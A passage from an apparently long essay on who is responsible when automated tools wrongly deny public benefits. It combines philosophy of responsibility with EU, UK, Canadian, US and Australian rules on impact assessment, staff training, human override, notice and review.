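The senior official who owns the tool has far more control, since she can change the threshold or switch the model off. But she sees only aggregate figures, which can look acceptable even when most of the errors concern cleaners with irregular hours. The provider's engineers understand the software better than either of them, but they may not know that an agency is stopping payments based on a score they designed for sorting files, and they can't prevent this once they have delivered the software. Each of them can therefore point to something that only one of the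 others knew or could have changed.

Some of these excuses are weak. Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee a harm, and many accept that a general expectation is enough. The manager who set the threshold could not know that the model would flag Rosa, but she could expect it to flag some honest people. If she never asked how many, her failure to ask was a benighting act.

### Many hands

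The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the standard account of what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. People commonly respond by holding either the person at the top responsible for everything or the organisation responsible as a whole. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that we should ask what each official caused and whether she acted freely and knowingly.

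*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses that officials offer. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large office, but if it excused one person, it would also excuse each of her possible replacements, and nobody would be responsible. An official who pleads ignorance is still responsible if a competent person would have expected mistakes of that kind, even if the official did not foresee the particular one. "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant, as they were for Aristotle's sea captain, who had to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship.

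Thompson also recommends describing the outcome as specifically as possible. No one person at HMRC caused all the trouble with child benefit, but the members of one workshop postponed the payroll check. They can't claim that a staff shortage forced them to, because they could have proposed opening fewer enquiries or delaying the rollout.

Thompson concedes that even after we use this method to apportion blame to everyone who deserves some, the harm may be much larger than all the individual faults combined. He still thinks investigators should name people. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to do so, and one of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this left later officials with poor guidance on what to do differently. Holmes's report on Robodebt, which named ministers and officials, is the better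 model on this point.

### Bugs, scapegoats and disclaimers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and identified three other barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as natural hazards that nobody is responsible for. People blame the computer, although it is no more responsible for the harm than a bullet is for a shooting. Software companies own their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

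Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which argues that machine learning has made them harder to overcome. Different teams define the problem, choose the data, train the model and monitor it, often starting from a model that another company trained for general purposes. The excuse about bugs has also become more plausible. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer promises that a system for detecting skin cancer will be right 94% of the time. When it misdiagnoses a patient, he can truthfully reply that he expected some errors.

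An expected error rate explains why a tool misjudges some people. It doesn't show that the rate was acceptable for the purpose, and it certainly doesn't excuse an agency that gives those people no way to correct the error. The person who receives the decision will find it hard to challenge the agency. According to the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2023), an applicant usually can't ask a computer for its reasons, gains nothing by blaming it, and may not know whom to petition instead.

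Cooper and colleagues describe tracing a harm back through the stages of a model's development as a technical problem that people can solve, even when many hands were involved. That seems right for public agencies, which can record who chose the data and who approved the threshold. An agency that kept no such record has caused part of the difficulty in tracing who was responsible.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

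*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) argues more radically that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, however good the records are. Normally, Matthias argues, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, because knowing what to expect gives her control. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement breaks down when a machine learns while it operates. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and nobody in the building had instructed it to do so. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame anyone, because nobody had enough control.

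The argument applies to less of public administration than its fame suggests. Matthias excludes programs made of explicit rules, because people can inspect and correct them. Robodebt and Australia's aged care tool therefore fall outside the gap. A fraud model that an agency trains once is an intermediate case. It has no readable rules, but the agency can test it on past claims, and the same claim will get the same score until somebody retrains it. Matthias's strongest case is a system that keeps learning during use, because any test of it soon goes out of date. An agency can keep its tests valid by freezing the model between them.

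He is also too quick to dismiss statistics. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift, and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. But a manager who sets a threshold for 10,000 claims is choosing an error rate. She knows roughly how many claimants she will harm, even if she doesn't know which ones, and she can be blamed for choosing badly.

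Other critics argue that there is no gap because somebody decided to use the machine. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has no control over whether it does harm. The same reasoning applies to an official who approves a fraud model, since she decides whether it will be used on claimants. Matthias had already argued that we can't do without learning machines because their tasks are too complex for anything simpler. That may be true of exploring planets, but it is much less convincing for welfare, where caseworkers selected claims for review long before they had models.

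A different reply accepts that there may be a responsibility gap and proposes to fill it in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), suggest that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree to answer for whatever a machine does, even if that agreement is her only connection to the harm. Thompson similarly proposes that organisations in general should appoint named overseers to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. If a fault then goes unrepaired, everyone knows whose job it was to deal with it. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most about an office usually have friends in it.

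### An error that nobody could have foreseen

Suppose that Rosa's agency has done everything well. It tested its model on recent claims, compared error rates between groups, published the results, trained Daniel and gave him time to check. Then a payroll company updates its software, and for one month the earnings records wrongly list two jobs for every cleaner at Rosa's firm. The model flags her. Daniel checks the official record, sees the second job, and refuses her claim. Suppose also that nobody could reasonably have expected the error.

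Matthias would say that nobody is to blame, and here he is right. Critics who point to the decision to deploy the tool can't show that it was wrong, because the agency took a reasonable risk with proper care. If deploying a tool were blameworthy whenever it later caused harm, hiring a caseworker would be too, since caseworkers also make mistakes. The critics can still say that this is an ordinary accident and that calling it a "gap" makes it sound stranger than it is. Matthias himself describes such an accident, in which a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm. Society blames nobody and shares the loss. Rosa, by contrast, bears the whole loss herself unless the agency steps in.

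Taking responsibility in advance helps most with this problem. An official who has agreed to answer for the tool must explain what happened, and the agency must pay Rosa what she lost. Rosa needs the explanation and the money more than she needs someone to blame. The agreement can make the official accountable, but it probably cannot make her blameworthy for something she had no means of knowing.

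Cases like this are also rare, because whether a mistake was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Nobody could have foreseen that particular software update, but anyone who works with other organisations' data should expect it to change without warning. By Thompson's standard, which concerns the kind of mistake, the agency should have had some procedure for noticing a sudden rise in second jobs. The excuse also soon stops applying, because once 20 cleaners have telephoned to say that they have only one job, the agency can foresee the next wrongful refusal.

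### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is concerned more with blame falling on the wrong person than with a lack of people to blame. The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, so pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

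An agency's assurance that a caseworker makes the final decision can shift blame to the caseworker. It makes them responsible for a refusal without giving them the time, information or authority to decide otherwise. When the refusal proves wrong, the agency can retrain or discipline them and leave the model unchanged.

An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that operators, besides taking blame, quietly correct a system's errors, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. Something similar may have happened at HMRC. Staff had weeded out bad matches during the pilot, so anyone who judged the scheme by the enquiries that followed would have overestimated the quality of the data and found it easier to believe that the scheme could work without those checks.

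The crumple zone describes where blame tends to fall, but not how much of it the operator deserves. A caseworker can't use Elish's argument as a defence if they had an hour for each file, a clear explanation of the score and full power to overrule it, and still approved everything unread.

### Meaningful human control over a benefit refusal

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for real human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which they wrote with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

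Suppose Rosa's sister lends her £900 in three monthly instalments, and the benefit rules ignore loans from relatives. The agency's tool counts every regular payment into a claimant's account as income, so it calculates that Rosa earns too much and recommends a refusal, which Daniel signs.

To check tracking, we change the relevant fact and see whether the decision changes with it. If the £900 had been wages, the refusal would have been correct. The tool recommends refusal whether or not the money was wages, so it does not respond to the legally relevant difference. Daniel could have corrected the decision by asking Rosa what the payments were. If his screen shows only a total, the software and staff together fail the tracking condition.

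To check tracing, we look for a person who understood the effect of the rule and saw it as theirs to answer for. Daniel doesn't know how the tool calculates income. The designer knows, but assumes that caseworkers will pick out the loans. The head of the service signed the approval without reading the technical description. All three took part, but none of them meets both conditions. The agency could fix this by properly explaining the tool to one senior official and telling her that she will answer for it.

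A tool can meet either condition and fail the other. If that senior official understands the rule about deposits and keeps it anyway, the tool meets the tracing condition but fails the tracking condition, because it still doesn't distinguish a loan from a wage. Conversely, a simple program that correctly separates loans from wages could meet the tracking condition with no caseworker involved. An advantage of the theory is that it doesn't treat a signature as proof of control. Its weakness is that people in an agency have conflicting reasons. A minister wants savings, and a tool might respond to that wish very well while refusing people who are entitled to help. The theory has to exclude such a tool through the word "relevant", and in a benefit case this works only if we already accept that legal entitlement comes before savings.

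### Discretion moves to the designers

The designer in Rosa's case made a decision that used to be Daniel's. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and use their own judgement. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter the facts into a program that guides or restricts what they decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program handles ordinary cases by itself, and the important people are its designers.

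Discretion survives automation because laws are rarely precise enough to program directly. Someone still has to decide what "income" means and what to do when a record is missing. Unlike a caseworker, a designer who misinterprets "income" never meets the people harmed by the mistake. Bovens and Zouridis accepted that programs make decisions more uniform, but they worried on constitutional grounds that legislatures and courts, which had learned to control officials who decide cases, had no comparable habit of supervising people who write software.

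In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron set out what the state owes people. Due process is the constitutional principle that government must give a person notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something important. One of her main examples is Colorado's benefits system. Programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into it, some of which denied people help they were legally entitled to. The programmers had in effect made new policy without the public consultation that American law normally requires.

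Citron proposes that systems keep an audit trail, a record of the rules and facts behind each decision, so that an agency can give proper notice of its reasons. She argues that officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also argues that agencies should open their code to the public, test it, and not automate decisions that call for judgement. She acknowledges that having an expert examine a program is expensive relative to one claimant's benefit, but notes that a fault found in one case can be corrected in thousands.

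These procedures would have exposed Robodebt's formula much earlier. They might not have stopped it, since the department carried on after losing at the tribunal. A fair hearing protects the next claimant only if the agency must apply the result to everyone. Citron's approach still has the merit of starting from the claimant. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that writing on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system, and argues that it should also cover whether the person subject to the decision can understand and contest it.

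### What institutions and individuals owe

An institution that adopts a tool exposes people to the tool's errors, usually without their consent, so it owes them a justification. It should be able to say why it needs the tool, how many people the tool will misjudge, and why the alternatives, including review by people alone, would be worse. This duty follows from the critics' point that deployment is a choice, and it applies as much to a spreadsheet as to a neural network.

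The duty to test follows from the knowledge condition, because not knowing something is a poor excuse when a test would have revealed it. The agency should test the tool together with the staff and procedures around it, and repeat the test when any of these changes. Elish's argument and the tracing condition support a duty to staff oversight properly. An agency that can't give caseworkers the time and authority to disagree with the tool should stop describing their signatures as a safeguard.

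The payroll error shows that the duty to repair harm doesn't depend on finding anyone at fault. A refund isn't always enough either. Ji argues that when a decision made with AI goes wrong, the institution should acknowledge and repair the alternatives it closed off. If Rosa lost her flat while the agency was wrongly withholding her rent support, paying the arrears won't get the flat back, so the agency should also help her find another.

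Individuals owe less, in proportion to their power. Everyone who relies on a tool should ask what its output means and how often it is wrong. Daniel can ask about the red banner, the senior official can ask which groups suffer most of the errors, and an engineer at the provider can ask what the agency does with the scores. An official who has good reason to think an output is wrong, and the authority to reject it, should refuse to act on it. If she lacks the authority, she should report the problem to someone who has it. She should also report it when she can correct her own case, because the same rule will be producing the same error in other officials' cases. Reporting the problem is not enough for a senior official who could suspend the tool.

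### The official who follows orders

Suppose Daniel's manager tells him to send debt notices based on a formula he thinks is wrong. He objects in writing, she replies that the lawyers have approved the formula, and he sends the notices.

Daniel has behaved correctly according to a traditional view of the civil service, which the sociologist Max Weber put most strongly. On this view, an official should state his objection, then carry out the order as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, while the politician at the top takes responsibility. There is a democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a minister but not a caseworker, and claimants would get very unequal treatment if every caseworker applied his own reading of the law.

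Thompson would excuse Daniel less readily. An order narrows an official's options, but we still have to ask which options were realistic. Daniel might have asked for the lawyers' advice, left the doubtful files open, requested a transfer or written to the ombudsman. The fact that a colleague would have sent the notices in his place does not excuse him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers interpret the knowledge condition strictly and hold that a person is blameworthy only if he was aware of acting wrongly, either at the time or when he earlier kept himself ignorant. On this view, Daniel is innocent if he sincerely trusted the lawyers. Others think he is blameworthy if he could have realised the truth from the files in front of him. The theory of meaningful human control doesn't settle whether Daniel is responsible, because its tracing condition requires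 only that one person in the chain understand the system and her responsibility for it, and that person may be his manager. Elish would ask whether the agency is blaming Daniel to protect the formula.

The most reasonable view is that a caseworker's responsibility grows over time. He may trust a legal assurance when he sends the first notices, since checking the law is not his job. That trust becomes harder to defend with every payslip that contradicts the formula, and after a few months he bears some of the blame. His manager bears more if she invented the lawyers' approval or never checked it. If the agency dismisses people who report problems, much of the caseworker's blame shifts to those who made it so risky to speak up.

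## What statutes and official rules require of institutions and staff

How much Daniel can do about a doubtful score depends partly on the law that governs his agency. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018. The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025. In Canada and the United States, the main rules are instructions from the centre of government to federal agencies. Australia has no general statute on the subject.

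### Which tools the rules cover

The AI Act covers a tool only if it is an AI system, which the European Commission describes as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may infer from patterns in data or from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Dividing a year's income by 26 involves no inference, so Robodebt would almost certainly have fallen outside the Act, and HMRC's 12-week rule for child benefit probably would have too.

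Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a spreadsheet as much as to a neural network, provided that it uses personal data and nobody takes a meaningful part in the decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers rules-based programs, along with anything else that assists or replaces an official's judgement. The American memorandum on high-impact AI excludes systems that only follow human-defined rules. Canada's scope suits public administration best, because under a definition that excludes rules-based systems, an agency could shed most of its duties by replacing a statistical model with a crude formula, even if the formula treated people worse.

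The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, and the systems it covers include tools that assess eligibility for public benefits and tools for policing, asylum and the courts. A provider can classify a tool in these areas as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people, as Rosa's fraud score does. Software that summarises asylum interviews is a harder case, because its provider could call the work preparatory even though the summary affects which facts an official notices.

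### The postponement of the high-risk duties

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a week before then, postponed them for Annex III tools to 2 December 2027. An agency already using a tool on that date has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the tool's design. Rosa's agency could therefore launch its fraud model in November 2027 and run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied.

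Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline 16 months after the original date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism in favour of a fixed date. They chose the Commission's final deadline as that date, which gave agencies certainty and the longest delay the Commission had suggested.

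The argument about missing standards is much stronger for providers than for agencies, because a company that must certify its design needs to know what inspectors will test. An agency doesn't need a technical standard to appoint a competent overseer or to tell Rosa that it used a tool, and it could have started doing both in 2026.

### Before use: assessing the harm

Before a public agency first uses an Annex III tool, it must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, unless the tool manages critical infrastructure such as road traffic or water supply. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how and how often the agency will use the tool, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they risk, and how people will oversee the tool. The assessment must also explain what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The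 agency sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when any of these details change.

A duty like the one in Article 27 could have helped in the child benefit case, where it did not apply. Someone would have had to record the HMRC workshop's decision to postpone the payroll check and explain what it meant for honest claimants. But Article 27 sets no level of harm at which an agency must abandon a tool, and the agency carries out the assessment itself.

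The 2026 amendment lets agencies refer to their data protection impact assessments, or include parts of them, where the two assessments overlap. This avoids duplicated work, but an agency may reuse a document that mostly concerns privacy when the threat to Rosa is losing her rent money. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires a data protection assessment if an agency systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases legally significant decisions on the results. The requirement also covers systems that use simple rules, and Britain has the same one.

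National parliaments may be able to require more of public bodies that use AI than the EU's AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum standard for public deployers, whereas the duties of providers are the same throughout the Union. If this is right, a country could require its welfare agency to consult claimants before launching a tool, but it couldn't impose stricter design rules on the company that supplies it.

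An agency that skips the assessment required by Article 27 faces whatever penalty its own country has set. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial copy of the consolidated text, gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties, but not of Article 27. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

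Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its directive on automated decision-making in 2019. Before launching a tool, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the tool on one of four levels, from level I, where the effects on people are brief and easy to reverse, to level IV, where they are permanent and irreversible. Experts must review any tool at level II or above. The level also determines how much training, explanation and human involvement the department must provide, so an official who underestimates the harm weakens these protections.

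The American rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum practices, including testing and an impact assessment before use, and must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't meet them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency might also argue that a tool's output isn't a "principal basis" for decisions because its caseworkers rely mainly on their own judgement. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run much of the country's welfare and most of its policing and bail.

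### Training and the new Article 4

From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required every provider and deployer of an AI system, high-risk or not, to ensure as far as it could that its staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, the amendment replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Organisations do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, but they must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they will use the tool, and the people it will affect.

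The Commission had proposed going further, by making itself and the member states responsible for fostering AI literacy in place of what it called "unspecified obligations on operators". Parliament and the Council kept a duty on the organisations themselves. *EU AI Act*, an article from the German learning platform AI Campus, is therefore right that AI literacy remains mandatory.

According to the amendment's preamble, the change was made because a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The change can also be defended on practical grounds, because the Act never defined a sufficient level and an inspector would have struggled to prove that an agency's staff fell below it. Under the new wording, an inspector can ask what the agency did and when.

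The argument about small firms doesn't apply to a national welfare agency, which can afford to train its staff and has power over people who can't go elsewhere. Under the new wording, such an agency might meet its duty by offering a general online course, even if no one learns from it. The old wording let a claimant's lawyer argue that Daniel's literacy was insufficient if he couldn't say how often the model was wrong. The agency can now answer that it offered a course.

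On balance, the change is reasonable for a small company that uses a chatbot but a mistake for public bodies that decide people's claims. Parliament and the Council could have kept the stricter duty only for public bodies. Article 26, which the amendment left in place, will require trained overseers for high-risk tools, but only from December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the AI Act's only training duty for someone in Daniel's position.

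Even the old standard might not have produced critical literacy. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A caseworker could meet this definition and still not know which claimants his agency's model tends to assess wrongly.

Canada requires more training as the stakes rise. Staff who use a level II tool must have documentation on how it works. At level III they must complete a course, and at level IV they must repeat it periodically and the department must be able to verify that they took it. The American memorandum requires agencies to train the people who operate a high-impact tool to interpret its output and manage its risks. Both rules call for instruction on the particular tool, which is more useful to Daniel than a general introduction to AI.

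### During use: oversight and the power to override

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that builds a high-risk tool (the provider) and the agency that uses it (the deployer). The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and stop the tool safely. An agency that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

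The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Daniel needs a supervisor's signature to reject a flag, he lacks the authority, however good his training. But the agency doesn't have to make every caseworker an overseer. It could hide the score from caseworkers, as DWP does, and assign oversight to a small team that studies the results. That team could more easily see that the tool keeps misjudging one group, but would be less likely to notice that Rosa's case is unusual.

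Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act splits responsibility for automation bias. The Act makes providers responsible for awareness of the bias, although the bias also depends on conditions at the agency. A provider can put a warning on Daniel's screen, but it can't reduce his 30 files a day. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring "necessary support", which should include enough time. But the phrase is vague, and an agency under pressure to clear a backlog will be tempted to read it narrowly. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guideline on Article 14, so agencies have some official advice well before the duty begins.

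Assessors can't overrule Australia's aged care tool. A high-risk AI system designed this way would plainly conflict with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to override such systems. But the Australian tool applies fixed rules, so it might fall outside the Act's definition of AI, in which case Article 14 wouldn't apply to a European agency using the same software.

The Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Yet if lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, national or EU law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken identification can deprive someone of their liberty.

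Deployers must also monitor their tools. If an agency has reason to think that a high-risk tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend the tool's use. This duty would have made it much harder for DHS to continue Robodebt after staff and tribunals had objected. The agency must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for benefit disputes, since people challenged some Robodebt debts years after the payments. An agency should keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

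Fines for breaching Article 26 are subject to the €15 million ceiling. The deployer pays the fine, and the Article sets no penalty for individual caseworkers. This is right for most failures of oversight, because the agency sets the workload and decides who may override the system. It also leaves the discipline of individual officials to employment rules, which in the Robodebt case didn't reach those who had left.

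In Canada, a tool at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Grading the requirement this way is sensible, because officials who had to sign thousands of trivial decisions would learn to sign without reading. In the United States, the memorandum requires clear accountability and human oversight suited to the risk, but leaves agencies to work out what this means for each tool.

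### Telling the person

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require an agency to inform people when it uses a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about them. Different rules apply to law enforcement. The notice does not have to explain anything further, so "We use an AI system to help assess claims" might be enough, although a claimant would not learn from it that the system had flagged them.

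Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Since the duty falls on the deployer, an agency that uses the system can't send the person to the software company for an answer.

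*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. By that test, telling Rosa "your claim scored 0.71" would be useless, whereas with "our records show that you have a second job" she would know exactly what to dispute.

According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right, which takes precedence. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it should matter most when an official relied on a tool but also took a real part in the decision, as happens in many decisions about benefits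 and visas.

It is unclear when people can start using the right. Before the amendment, Austria's social affairs ministry told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025), and Parliament and the Council did not move that date. But they postponed Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, to December 2027, so an agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. Rosa could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Her reading is plausible, but an agency with an older tool has a second argument, because the grace period for such tools covers the whole Regulation, not only the postponed duties. In the worst case, she might have to wait until 2030.

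An agency that refuses an explanation faces national penalties, as it does for breaching Article 27. People can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85.

Canadian departments must tell people when a decision will involve automation, and at the higher levels they must also explain how and why they reached a refusal. In the United States, a 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, but the later M-25-21 has no such general requirement. Someone who doesn't know that a tool contributed to a refusal is unlikely to question its data, even if she has a right of appeal.

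### Review by a person under Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

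Public agencies normally rely on Article 22's exception for decisions that the law authorises, which doesn't itself guarantee human intervention. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the legislature decides the details. Claimants in different member states may therefore have quite different rights when the same kind of program decides their cases. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

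The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined. The courts decide how large a part an official must play before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission had separately proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would stay, but a company could rely on a contract even where a person could have made the decision. This would help banks and insurers more than benefit offices, whose authority comes from statute.

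### The British rules on meaningful human involvement

Britain has replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply retroactively.

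Organisations can now make significant decisions by solely automated means on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided they offer four safeguards. They must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, so an agency has less freedom to automate decisions on disability claims, which involve health records, than to automate a check on earnings.

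The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sees this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The change is smaller than it sounds for public agencies, because statutes already authorised many of their automated decisions. But it relies more on the affected person to act, and a right of challenge would have done little for child benefit claimants who never opened HMRC's letters.

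These rules do not apply to agencies' decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. The ICO published draft guidance on meaningful involvement, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. In its impact assessment for the draft, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal note for employers, describes the test as whether someone can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

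By that standard, Daniel's involvement would be meaningful if he could look into Rosa's payments and reject the flag himself, but not if he only confirmed results after the agency had stopped her money. If the agency wrongly believed that its caseworkers were meaningfully involved, it would probably have offered nobody the four safeguards and so broken the law in every significant case.

Ministers can make regulations specifying which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. This could give agencies some certainty, but it could also allow a government to declare a weak check good enough. The ICO can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and order changes to how an agency uses data.

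*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act 2018 that Parliament has since rewritten, sets out parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under these rules, a legal effect makes a decision significant only if that effect is adverse. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

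Canada's directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but it creates no new appeal. The Treasury Board enforces the directive through the government's internal management rules, and there are no fines. The American memorandum requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. It creates no right that a person could enforce in court, so a claimant who is denied a review must rely on other law.

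### Australia's disclosure duty and pending bills

In Australia, almost all of these protections depend on particular statutes. The Attorney-General's Department has been working on a common framework since Holmes recommended one. In a 2024 paper, it sought views on safeguards before a tool's launch, during its operation and in individual decisions. No general statute has followed. The federal policy on responsible use of AI makes staff training mandatory, but it covers only AI, and programs such as Robodebt's were not AI in any useful sense.

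From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will impose a general duty on agencies and companies that use personal information in a computer program to make decisions that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making such decisions. Their privacy policies must state what kinds of personal information the program uses and what kinds of decisions it makes or contributes to. The privacy regulator can enforce this duty.

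The duty covers simple programs as well as machine learning, which is an advantage over the AI Act, but it only requires a general statement on a website. Under this rule, DHS would have had to disclose that a program used tax records to help identify welfare debts, but not that the program averaged annual income, which was the fact people needed. DHS also would not have had to tell Liam, the warehouse worker with the false debt, that the program had calculated it.

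A private member's bill from September 2026 would regulate automated decisions more generally. Such bills seldom become law in Australia without the government's support, and this one gives affected people no rights until it is enacted.

A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, would let a government agency automate determinations that require evaluation. Deciding whether a support is "reasonable and necessary", the scheme's central test, requires evaluation in a way that checking whether someone is under 65 does not. People who know the same disabled person well can disagree about whether a support meets that test. Parliament should not grant this power without letting an official replace the result, the protection the Ombudsman found missing in aged care.

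### Training, override, notice and review compared

| Regime | Training | Override | Notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Measures to support AI literacy now; trained overseers for high-risk tools from December 2027 | Overseers must be able to disregard, reverse or stop a high-risk tool, from December 2027 | Agency informs the person, from December 2027; explanation on request, with a disputed start date | Complaint to the market surveillance authority, but no general right to a new decision |
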